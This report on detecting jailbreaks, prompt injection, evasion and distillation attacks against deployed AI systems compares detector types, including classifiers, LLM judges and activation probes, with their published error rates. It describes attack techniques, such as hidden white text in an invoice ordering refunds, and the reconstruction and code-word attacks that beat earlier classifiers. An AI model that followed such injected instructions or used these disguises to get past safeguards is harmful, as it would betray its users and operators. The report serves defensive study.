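# Detecting hostile inputs to AI systems in live use: monitoring requirements and organisational readiness

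## Hostile inputs, and what it means to detect them in time

A hostile input is material that someone gives an AI system to make it act against the interests of the people who run or use it. It can be a sentence typed into a chatbot, a line of white text in a PDF, a sticker on a road sign, or a million ordinary questions sent from a batch of fake accounts. Researchers usually call it an "adversarial input", and their field, adversarial machine learning, is older than chatbots. In 2004 they showed that carefully worded messages could get past the simple statistical models in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool a neural network. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and sets out a common vocabulary for NIST, the US standards institute.

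Attackers can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it by planting material in its training data, but that calls for other defences. This report focuses on systems in live use and on detectors, which are components that score an input, an output or an action as hostile or harmless. Real-time detection means flagging a hostile input early enough to stop the output or action it would cause.

### The main kinds

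A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. For example, a homework helper for children might refuse to write insults, but write them when a pupil asks it to play a pirate who is rude to everyone on deck. Besides role-play, Vassilev and colleagues list requests written in an encoding such as base64, sensitive words split into pieces, translation into a language that the safety training barely covered, and conversations that approach the forbidden subject over several innocent-looking turns. These techniques still work to some degree on leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a safety benchmark on which several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

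Prompt injection puts instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them instead of its rightful instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a shop's chatbot has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the shop wrote and customers do not see. A customer asks the bot to repeat every sentence in the conversation so far, and it recites the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed requests like this one recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

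An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the system, by writing something the system will later read, such as a document, an email, a web page or a search result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a nastier version, in which white text in a supplier's email directs an assistant to forward confidential messages to an outside address. The victim is the assistant's own user, who sees nothing odd.

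Hostile text aimed at AI agents is already in circulation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Hostile inputs can also come from legitimate companies. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending visiting AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, as an anti-abuse measure. The company promised in December 2026 to stop.

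Papers use these terms differently. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) divides prompt injection into direct and indirect, as NIST does, while *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, uses "prompt injection" only for instructions that come through external sources. Published scores for detecting "prompt injection" may therefore come from quite different tests.

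In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts images or records into categories, puts it in the wrong category. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to defeat a sign detector, and printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. With records, evasion can be as simple as splitting one large transfer into several small ones. Attackers outside the laboratory seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake log-in pages that collect passwords), which had passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. About 100 of these were evasion attempts, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing the changes. The face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020,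 including by people wearing masks or holding up photographs of someone else.

Copying a model by repeated queries differs from other attacks because no single query need contain anything wrong. A firm could send a rival's translation system a million everyday sentences and train its own system on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and laboratories do it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to illicit distillation by three Chinese laboratories, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer might also reach. Even so, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut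 the harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent.

### One message through a claims assistant

An imaginary insurer runs a claims assistant on a language model. The company that supplies the model is the provider, and the insurer, which has built it into its operations, is the deployer. The assistant handles 100,000 messages a day, reads the attachments that customers send, and can issue small refunds without human approval.

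An honest customer writes in about a cracked windscreen and attaches the garage's invoice. Someone at the garage has used a line of white text on the invoice to instruct any AI system that reads it to refund part of the bill to an account the garage controls. Somebody could notice this at any of six points.

| Observation point | What happens to the claim | What there is to notice |
|---|---|---|
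| Arrival | The message and its attachment reach the insurer | The wording of the message, the type of file, the sender's account and how often it writes |
| Retrieved documents | The assistant opens the invoice and looks up the policy and earlier letters | White text, or sentences addressed to a machine |
| Model state | The model turns all this text into internal numerical values | Patterns in those values that tend to accompany injected instructions |
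| Output | The model drafts a reply and asks for a refund | A refund that the customer never requested |
| Tool call | The assistant sends the payment software an amount and an account number | An account that appears nowhere in the customer's file |
| Effect | Money leaves the insurer | Several refunds to one account, or a complaint |

A check on the customer's message alone finds nothing here, because the message itself is harmless. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists retrieved documents, tool outputs and third-party interfaces as routes by which hostile text reaches a model outside the user's own channel. Each can deliver new hostile text after that initial check has finished.

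Nobody automatically sees all six points. An insurer that rents its model over the internet normally can't read the model state, because only the party running the model can. The provider can't see the insurer's payment ledger.

### Deadlines and responses

How fast detection must be depends on what it is meant to prevent. The deadline is tightest when the answer itself is the harm, as with a jailbreak or a leaked system prompt. The detector must then flag the input before the model answers, which leaves perhaps a second or two to examine the input, the documents and (if it has access) the model state.

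A later deadline for detection falls just before an action takes effect. The windscreen refund does no damage until it is paid. If the insurer's payment software sends refunds in a nightly batch, there may be hours to catch it, with the assistant's output and tool call as additional evidence. If the software pays at once, this deadline comes almost immediately after the earlier one. The time available for detection therefore depends partly on how quickly the designers chose to have the software act on the assistant's requests.

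The last deadline is to detect the input soon enough to limit harm. By then the money has gone, but the bank may recall it, and the insurer can suspend refunds on that garage's invoices before forty more arrive. Detection this late is not real-time in the strict sense, but it is often the only realistic aim against model copying, because the pattern becomes visible only after many queries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the earliest activity the company observed to the first week of July.

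Once a detector has flagged something, the system can block it, hold it for a person to review, or log it and let it through. Blocking meets any deadline, but it denies service to honest customers whose messages trip the detector. Holding is gentler but works only if a reviewer is free before the deadline. Logging stops nothing by itself, but the later deadline depends on it because nobody can trace a run of bad refunds without records. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. He notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal one in its early stages. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommend a subtler response,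 slightly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive so that the stolen data is worth less.

Vassilev and colleagues say that detecting when a model is under attack is one of the field's unsolved problems. They cite Florian Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to building a classifier that such examples cannot fool, a problem researchers have worked on for more than a decade without fully solving.

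### Counting a detector's errors

Most detectors give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag it when the score passes a chosen threshold. The insurer could test its detector on 1,000 messages that it already knows to be hostile or harmless. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

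The detection rate is the share of hostile inputs that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are hostile, here 80 out of 98, or about 82%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is of little use to a buyer, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90% on this test, compared with 96% for this detector.

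Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer messages. It might then flag 60 hostile messages and only 3 harmless ones, which raises precision to 95% but lets twice as many attacks through. The right threshold depends on whether a missed attack or a blocked customer does more harm. A detection rate means very little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. A tenth of the test messages were hostile, but the share in live traffic is usually far smaller, so the same detector is usually less precise there.

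Developers often publish a different figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their aim. The detection rate cannot be calculated from it, because an undetected attack still fails if the model does not follow the injected instruction. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with no added safeguards, and the other 92% failed without any detector.

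### Why rules from software security transfer poorly

Security teams have decades of practice with hostile input to ordinary software, and the obvious approach is to reuse what they know. The classic case is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If an attacker types a fragment of it into a web form, a carelessly written program may pass it to the database, which executes it. The proper fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends its command and the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot execute the text as a command, whatever the visitor types.

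Prompt injection arises from the same flaw as SQL injection, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. David C argues that the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes the operator's instructions from untrusted text, such as a stranger's invoice. Developers can train a model to favour the operator, or they can label the untrusted text, and both help, but neither separates instructions from data as strictly as a database does. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

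The deny-list, a set of known bad phrases to block, is most of what remains of the old toolkit. It misses attacks and also blocks harmless messages. An attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways, write it in code, or draw the forbidden word out of keyboard characters. Malware writers have less freedom, because a disguised program must still run. The garage's hidden line could read like a dull note on payment procedure, with no suspicious word in it, while a customer's message saying "please ignore my previous instructions, I attached the wrong invoice" is blocked.

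*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* cites a 2025 collection by Pathade of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts. Many of them worked on several different models, which suggests that successful attacks share recurring features. A detector trained on examples can pick up features that a list of phrases cannot. Exact rules still work where the data has a fixed form. For example, a rule can check whether an account number matches the one on file, however persuasive the text that led to the refund.

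### Three views of detection

Those who defend AI systems disagree about how far to rely on detection. One view is that a classifier should screen all untrusted input to the model, as Anthropic does in its browser agent, because good classifiers stop most attacks before they have any effect. David C takes the opposing view that some attacks will always get through, so designers should focus mainly on restricting what a deceived model can do. A third view is that detection can work if it also covers what the system does and who is using it, since an attack may use innocent-looking text and be detectable only from behaviour. This view fits the advice from NSA, CISA and FBI to monitor accounts, networks and patterns of use as well as prompts.

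An insurer can combine screening, restriction and monitoring, but its budget and its customers' patience are limited, and the views differ on which to prioritise. In the windscreen claim, screening works only if it finds the line of white text in the invoice. Restriction works even if nobody notices the line, because the payment software refuses any account not already on the customer's file. Monitoring may miss the first refund but catch the garage at the fourth.

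## The case for screening every input with a classifier

The insurer in the windscreen example cannot retrain the model it rents, but it can put a detector in front of it and replace the detector when attackers change their methods. New detectors can be quick to make. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) adapted each of four text models for detection in 15 to 18 minutes on rented hardware. Retraining a large commercial model takes far longer and may change how it treats honest customers.

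Screening also acts before the model has produced anything harmful, and in at least one field it stops most attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first detectors of this kind, built to block requests for help with weapons, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

An attacker often has to disguise a request to get past a detector, and the disguise can make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when they asked plainly, but only 32.3% and 49% when they used two disguises that had beaten earlier detectors. A detector can therefore make an attack less useful even when it fails to catch it. But accuracy fell much less with one disguise than with the other, so a better disguise might reduce it very little.

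The strength of this argument depends on the detector. The slowest type takes over a thousand times as long as the fastest, and accuracy also varies widely.

### Five types of detector

Pattern rules are the simplest type and include the deny-lists described earlier. Besides known phrases, a scanner can look for tags that imitate the model's formatting, comments hidden in a web page, and long runs of encoded characters. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed such a scanner at under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. This type of scanner doesn't learn from data, so someone has to keep its rules up to date.

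A small text classifier learns from examples instead. Developers collect thousands of texts, label each one hostile or harmless, and adjust a neural network until its scores match the labels. Many use DeBERTa, a family of compact models that analyse text but do not generate it. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested has about 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and takes around 10 milliseconds on a graphics processor. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a set of even simpler networks that need about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They were roughly 400 times faster than full language models on the same machine, though two of the full language models detected attacks more accurately. Because the classifier only turns text into a score, an attacker is less likely to change its verdict by writing instructions or arguments to it.

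Some classifiers are small language models that write out a verdict. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports delays of about 53 to 153 milliseconds for three of them, but notes that such times depend on the hardware and software around the model. Buyers can compare detectors within one test, but may see different delays on their own systems.

Embedding comparison first turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple classifier can then use these numbers to categorise the text. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), making the embedding took 35 milliseconds and classifying it took as little as 2 more. But the slowest 1% of requests took around 300 milliseconds or longer, which matters for a service that promises everyone a prompt answer.

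Sekar and colleagues use embeddings differently, by measuring how far a suspect text has drifted in meaning from a clean version of itself:

drift = 1 − (cosine similarity of the two embeddings)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so identical texts have a drift of 0. An email with an added instruction to forward passwords should drift further than one with a corrected typing error. The method classified 91% to 96% of 51,603 pairs of texts correctly, depending on the embedding model, with an average false alarm rate of 2.9%. But the test supplied a clean counterpart for every suspect text, and an insurer reading a stranger's invoice has no clean version to compare it with.

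A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text and written instructions for deciding whether it is an attack. Its operators can change the policy without any training by editing those instructions. Zhang and colleagues report a delay of about 1.5 seconds per call. Because a judge also processes the attacker's words as language, an attacker can try to address it directly.

An activation probe is a small formula or network that scores a message using the protected model's internal state rather than the text. Its inputs are activations, the thousands of internal numbers the model produces for each token as it processes the message. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on, so a new model needs a new probe.

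In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a version that needs few examples. It is for assistants with a narrow job, such as a recipe helper that should refuse requests about anything else. They feed the model about 30 pairs of questions, one allowed and one forbidden in each pair, and average the differences between the activations. This gives a direction in the model state that corresponds to "outside my job", and new messages score high if their activations point the same way. The method took 0.11 seconds per query and missed fewer than 1% of the attacks in their tests. It might do less well on the garage's hidden line, because paying refunds is part of a claims assistant's job.

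Other detectors of this type use attention, the part of the model state that records how strongly each token draws on each other token. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to address a common cause of false alarms. Many injection detectors treat any instruction in a document as hostile, but harmless documents often contain instructions too. A grammar tool, for instance, may return the advice to "simplify complex sentences". *AlignSentinel* trains a classifier to distinguish between instructions that conflict with the assistant's task, instructions that fit it, and text with no instructions. Conflicting instructions tend to go with weaker attention to the task.

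Zhang and colleagues ran examples of all five types on the same 450 items, 255 of them attacks. They made the set hard on purpose, with many attacks inside long web pages, emails or code, and innocent instructions in more than half of the harmless items.

| Detector | Typical delay | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | under 1 ms | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| Embedding with a simple classifier | about 10 ms | 74.5% | 44.1% |
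| Small text classifier (DeBERTa) | about 10 ms | 76.9% | 32.8% |
| Attention-based detector (AlignSentinel) | about 60 ms | 55.7% | 19.5% |
| Judge (GPT-4o) | about 1.5 s | 88.2% | 2.1% |

On this material, none of the cheap detectors could block messages by itself without turning away a large share of honest customers. The judge is much better overall, but it missed 9 of the 42 attacks that tried to misuse the assistant's tools, while the DeBERTa classifier caught all 42.

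Zhang and colleagues exploit such differences with a router that looks up how each detector did on similar past inputs, runs the lightweight ones predicted to be right, and calls the judge only if their vote is uncertain. This system detected 93.7% of attacks and took 40% less time in total than sending everything to the judge, but its false alarm rate was 7.2%, more than three times the judge's. Lightweight screening of all traffic therefore looks most promising as the first stage of a cascade, and the best-documented example comes from Anthropic.

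### Constitutional Classifiers++

The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic writes the rules and has language models generate training examples of both permitted and prohibited content. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making listed chemical weapons. To change the policy, Anthropic changes the rules and generates new examples.

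The first generation used two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply. Attackers evaded them in two ways. In a reconstruction attack, they scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program and told the model to assemble the question and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, they had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Each classifier passed the text it checked because the prompt looked like programming and the reply looked like cookery.

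Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then rechecks the growing exchange as the model writes. A reply about food flavorings looks much more suspicious when read with a prompt that defines the term. In tests by paid attackers, this roughly halved the rate of serious breaches. However, the safeguards needed 50% more computation because a larger model had to read every reply.

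In a cascade, a classifier about a third of the size screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% to the stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so that stage can flag many inputs without refusing any users. The cascade, newer models and engineering improvements together made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier alone.

### How the probe works

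To save more, the team replaced the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe, the simplest kind of activation probe. At each token it calculates

probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

ψ is the list of activations at that token from all the model's layers (its successive processing stages). W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then sums the products and b to get a raw score, which can be any number. The function σ maps this score to a value between 0 and 1, with a raw score of 0 becoming 0.5.

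Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter Gemma classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

A raw score can jump at a single odd word, and one jump would be enough to stop an innocent reply. The team therefore averages the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens during training:

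averaged score at token t = (z at t + z at t−1 + … + z at t−15) ÷ 16

where z is the raw score. Content now counts as harmful only if the evidence lasts for a phrase or so. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing just one number between tokens.

Training the probe requires a measure of error, called the loss. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about laboratory safety, and the user goes on to ask for a weapon in only one of them. If every token counts equally in the loss, training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, because half the exchanges that begin this way are labelled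 "harmful".

The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving each token a weight that grows exponentially with its averaged score:

weight at token t = exp(averaged score at t ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all tokens)

loss = sum over all tokens of (weight × error at that token)

The setting τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and Anthropic uses 1. In a harmful exchange with averaged scores of −3, −1 and 2 at three points (invented numbers), the weights are under 1%, about 5% and about 95%. The probe is barely penalised for calling the opening harmless, which it was, and training concentrates on the point where the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm takes nearly all the weight, so the same rule penalises it. This suits live use, where one flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

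The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack campaigns, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. It beat the small external classifier and almost matched the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything on its own.

In the final system the probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

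final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For instance, if the probe gives an input a suspicious score of 1 and the classifier gives it a harmless score of −2, the final score is −0.35, which leans harmless. The combination did better than either detector alone and better than a pair of external classifiers, probably because a probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes.

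### What happened on live traffic and under attack

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 would get a second check and 50 would end in a refusal.

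For the attack tests, Anthropic paid bounties of up to $35,000 to outsiders who tried to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight.

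Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems they built along the way. Computing cost is relative to their own version of the first-generation system.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate prompt and reply classifiers) | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
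| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade (probe, then probe plus classifier) | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing bill for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even with the last-generation system, they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the bounty rules and replaced half the questions between campaigns. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

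Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the higher figure comes from the original system as published in 2025. Anthropic's later version of that system refused 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The precision is also unknown, because the flag rate does not measure how many of the flagged exchanges were hostile.

Anthropic describes the threshold as a "safety margin" around clearly harmful requests. The classifier blocks some harmless requests within that margin as a precaution. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

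The whole system targets requests for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its figures do not apply to prompt injection. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a sentence asking for a refund is harmless in a customer's letter and hostile in white text on the garage's invoice, so an injection detector has to work out who wrote the sentence and what the assistant is meant to be doing. Such a detector might reach similar figures, but it would need to be tested separately to establish that.

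### Probes at other companies

Two other developers have built probes to detect misuse of models for cyberattacks, a harder subject because hostile requests closely resemble ordinary security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to put probes into its public Gemini models. The best probes performed about as well as a Gemini model used as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper also tested cascades, which use the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and send the cases in between, around 8% of the total, to the judge. One cascade had a lower error rate than the judge alone, with false alarms weighted most heavily, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

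The Google team also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a whole document dilutes the signal from a few hostile words. The team addressed this by basing the probe's verdict on the highest-scoring tokens. This is relevant to any system that reads thirty-page attachments, though the team found that its techniques did little against adaptive attackers.

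*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the developer Reflection AI that has a memory, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The company trained it on more than a million labelled passages from the work of AI agents, using a variant of Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. With the probe on a separate graphics processor, the main model's output slowed by only 0.6%.

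Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on their model and estimated that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, which is too late if the text has already reached the user. Replaying recorded attacks also doesn't test how attackers would adapt to the probe.

### A judge for live chatbots

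Few deployers can build a probe, since most rent their models, but any of them can use an LLM judge if they can accept the delay. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested whether small general-purpose models could act as judges within live time limits. They work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which uses the resulting judge as a shared safeguard for public service chatbots.

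The judge has to fill in a form before it reaches a verdict. It first strips away any framing, such as "for a novel" or "for a research paper", to find the underlying request. It then assigns the request to a category. "Restore the previous version" is an ordinary work instruction, even though it sounds like a command. The history of cyber warfare is general knowledge, but a detailed guide to carrying out an attack is not. The judge next rates the possible harm and briefly criticises its own draft verdict. Finally, it gives its answer with high, medium or low confidence, which the system converts to a score between 0 and 1.

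The test set held 929 prompts. The 770 harmless ones came from real chatbot traffic and included commands that look like attacks. An automated attack tool generated the 159 hostile ones. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and these totals.

| Detector | Delay | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (small text classifier) | 0.04 s | 15.7% | 4.8% | 40.3% |
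| gpt-oss-safeguard (specialised safety model) | 0.53 s | 73.6% | 1.9% | 88.6% |
| Judge on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 s | 86.8% | 3.9% | 82.1% |
| Judge on Gemini 3 Flash preview | 2.02 s | 91.8% | 4.8% | 79.8% |
| Judge on GPT-5.1 | 4.04 s | 78.6% | 0.4% | 97.7% |

The form of the prompt seems to matter. With every model they tried, Le and colleagues' prompt got better results than a rival prompt from OpenAI that asks for a verdict directly. Letting the models reason at length beforehand did not help, and adding more judges did not help in most cases. Two well-matched models could beat one, but all the groups of four did worse than their best three.

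GovTech chose Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for live use. A delay of 1.5 seconds is tolerable in a chatbot, though it uses up most of the time available before an answer. It would be harder to accept in an agent that reads forty web pages in one task. The study is small and its attacks all came from one tool, so the detection rates may overstate or understate how well the judge catches attacks written by people. Precision would be lower on live traffic than in this test, where 17% of the prompts were hostile, so the people who read flagged messages would waste more time on harmless ones.

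### Scanning what the model reads

For prompt injection, screening has to cover everything untrusted that the model reads. Anthropic does this for its browser agent, which reads the open web and can click, type and download. According to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5, classifiers look for commands in hidden text, doctored images and deceptive buttons, and Claude changes how it proceeds when they detect one.

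Anthropic tested the browser agent with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts at each scenario and combined techniques known to work. The company calls a 1% attack success rate a significant improvement but still a "meaningful risk", and says the problem is far from solved. It also trains the model itself to resist injections, so the classifiers alone do not explain the improvement. Even a provider that favours screening does not promise that it will catch every attack. The best argument for screening is that it removes most attacks using few resources and leaves fewer for other defences.

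### Products to buy or download

The large cloud companies all sell screening as a setting on their AI platforms. Microsoft's version, Prompt Shields, has one shield that examines what the user types and another that examines documents, emails and web pages for hidden instructions. A deployer can apply the document shield to tool responses as well as to user input. When a shield detects something, it can either block the request or annotate it and let it through.

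To reduce false alarms, Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to annotating, or exempting trusted sources from the document scan. The insurer should consider exemptions carefully, because documents from a garage it has dealt with for years might then go unscanned. An optional feature called spotlighting re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's words. It is off by default, uses more tokens, can push a large document over the size limit, and occasionally leads the model to mention the encoding to the user.

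Amazon's equivalent is a filter in Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it covers jailbreaks, attempts to override the developer's instructions and, in the higher tier, attempts to extract the system prompt. The deployer sets the filter's strength, from none to high, and chooses whether it blocks attacks or only detects them.

An attack can closely resemble a developer's own instructions ("You are a chemistry expert…"), so some ways of calling the model require the developer to mark the user's text with special tags. Without tags, the prompt-attack filter checks nothing. Developers can easily miss this because the other Bedrock filters check the whole prompt when tags are missing, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. When tags are used, text outside them goes unchecked, so the insurer would have to put the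 invoice inside them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found, while building their system, that ordinary software bugs worked as jailbreaks. AWS also advises customers to log prompts and watch for trends in what the guardrails block.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists blocking injections and jailbreaks among the product's uses. It also lists extracting and scanning the text inside PDFs, which is where the garage's white line would be. The deployer sets the confidence level at which Model Armor reports a match. "High" limits reports to the clearest cases, while "low and above" also includes low-confidence matches.

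Organisations that would rather not send customers' documents to another company can download a detector and run it themselves. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) covers fifteen, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters), ProtectAI, Sentinel and PIGuard. They read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 400 to 1,500 English words, so the deployer must split longer documents and check each piece. LLM Guard, a toolkit that scans both prompts and replies, can use the ProtectAI classifier to detect injections, as it did in the tests in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*.

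A deployer that hosts an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can also run activation probes. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software for running them inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. A probe can run as a step in generating the answer, where it can stop the model before the next token, or in parallel, where it adds no delay but may flag a problem too late. The deployer also decides in advance whether a request stops or goes through unchecked if a probe takes too long.

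## The case for limiting damage because detection will fail

In a December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He counts detectors among the techniques that only make an attack less likely to work. He wants security teams and the managers who own the remaining risk to know that no product will remove it. If an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, he says, the job may not be a good one for a language model.

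### An "inherently confusable deputy"

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The garage in the windscreen example can't pay itself from the insurer's account, but the claims assistant can, so the garage works through the assistant. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no firm boundary between its operator's instructions and a stranger's text, so such a check is unreliable inside the model. Designers should therefore assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

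Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that programmers dealt with SQL injection by changing how software handles data, not by getting better at recognising attacks. Parameterised queries are possible because SQL has a grammar, so the database can determine the command before it receives the visitor's text. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation of commands from data has to happen outside the model. The insurer can do this because, although an invoice may contain any sentence, a refund request has only a few fields, and ordinary code can check each one.

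David C also fears that generative AI is heading for a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protection. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the attacks rare.

This argument rules out guaranteed detection, but it does not establish how many attacks a detector catches in practice. The acceptable miss rate depends on how much damage a missed attack can do. A detector that misses one attack in a hundred may be good enough for an assistant that can refund £20, but far from adequate for one that can empty an account.

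### Restrictions on the claims assistant

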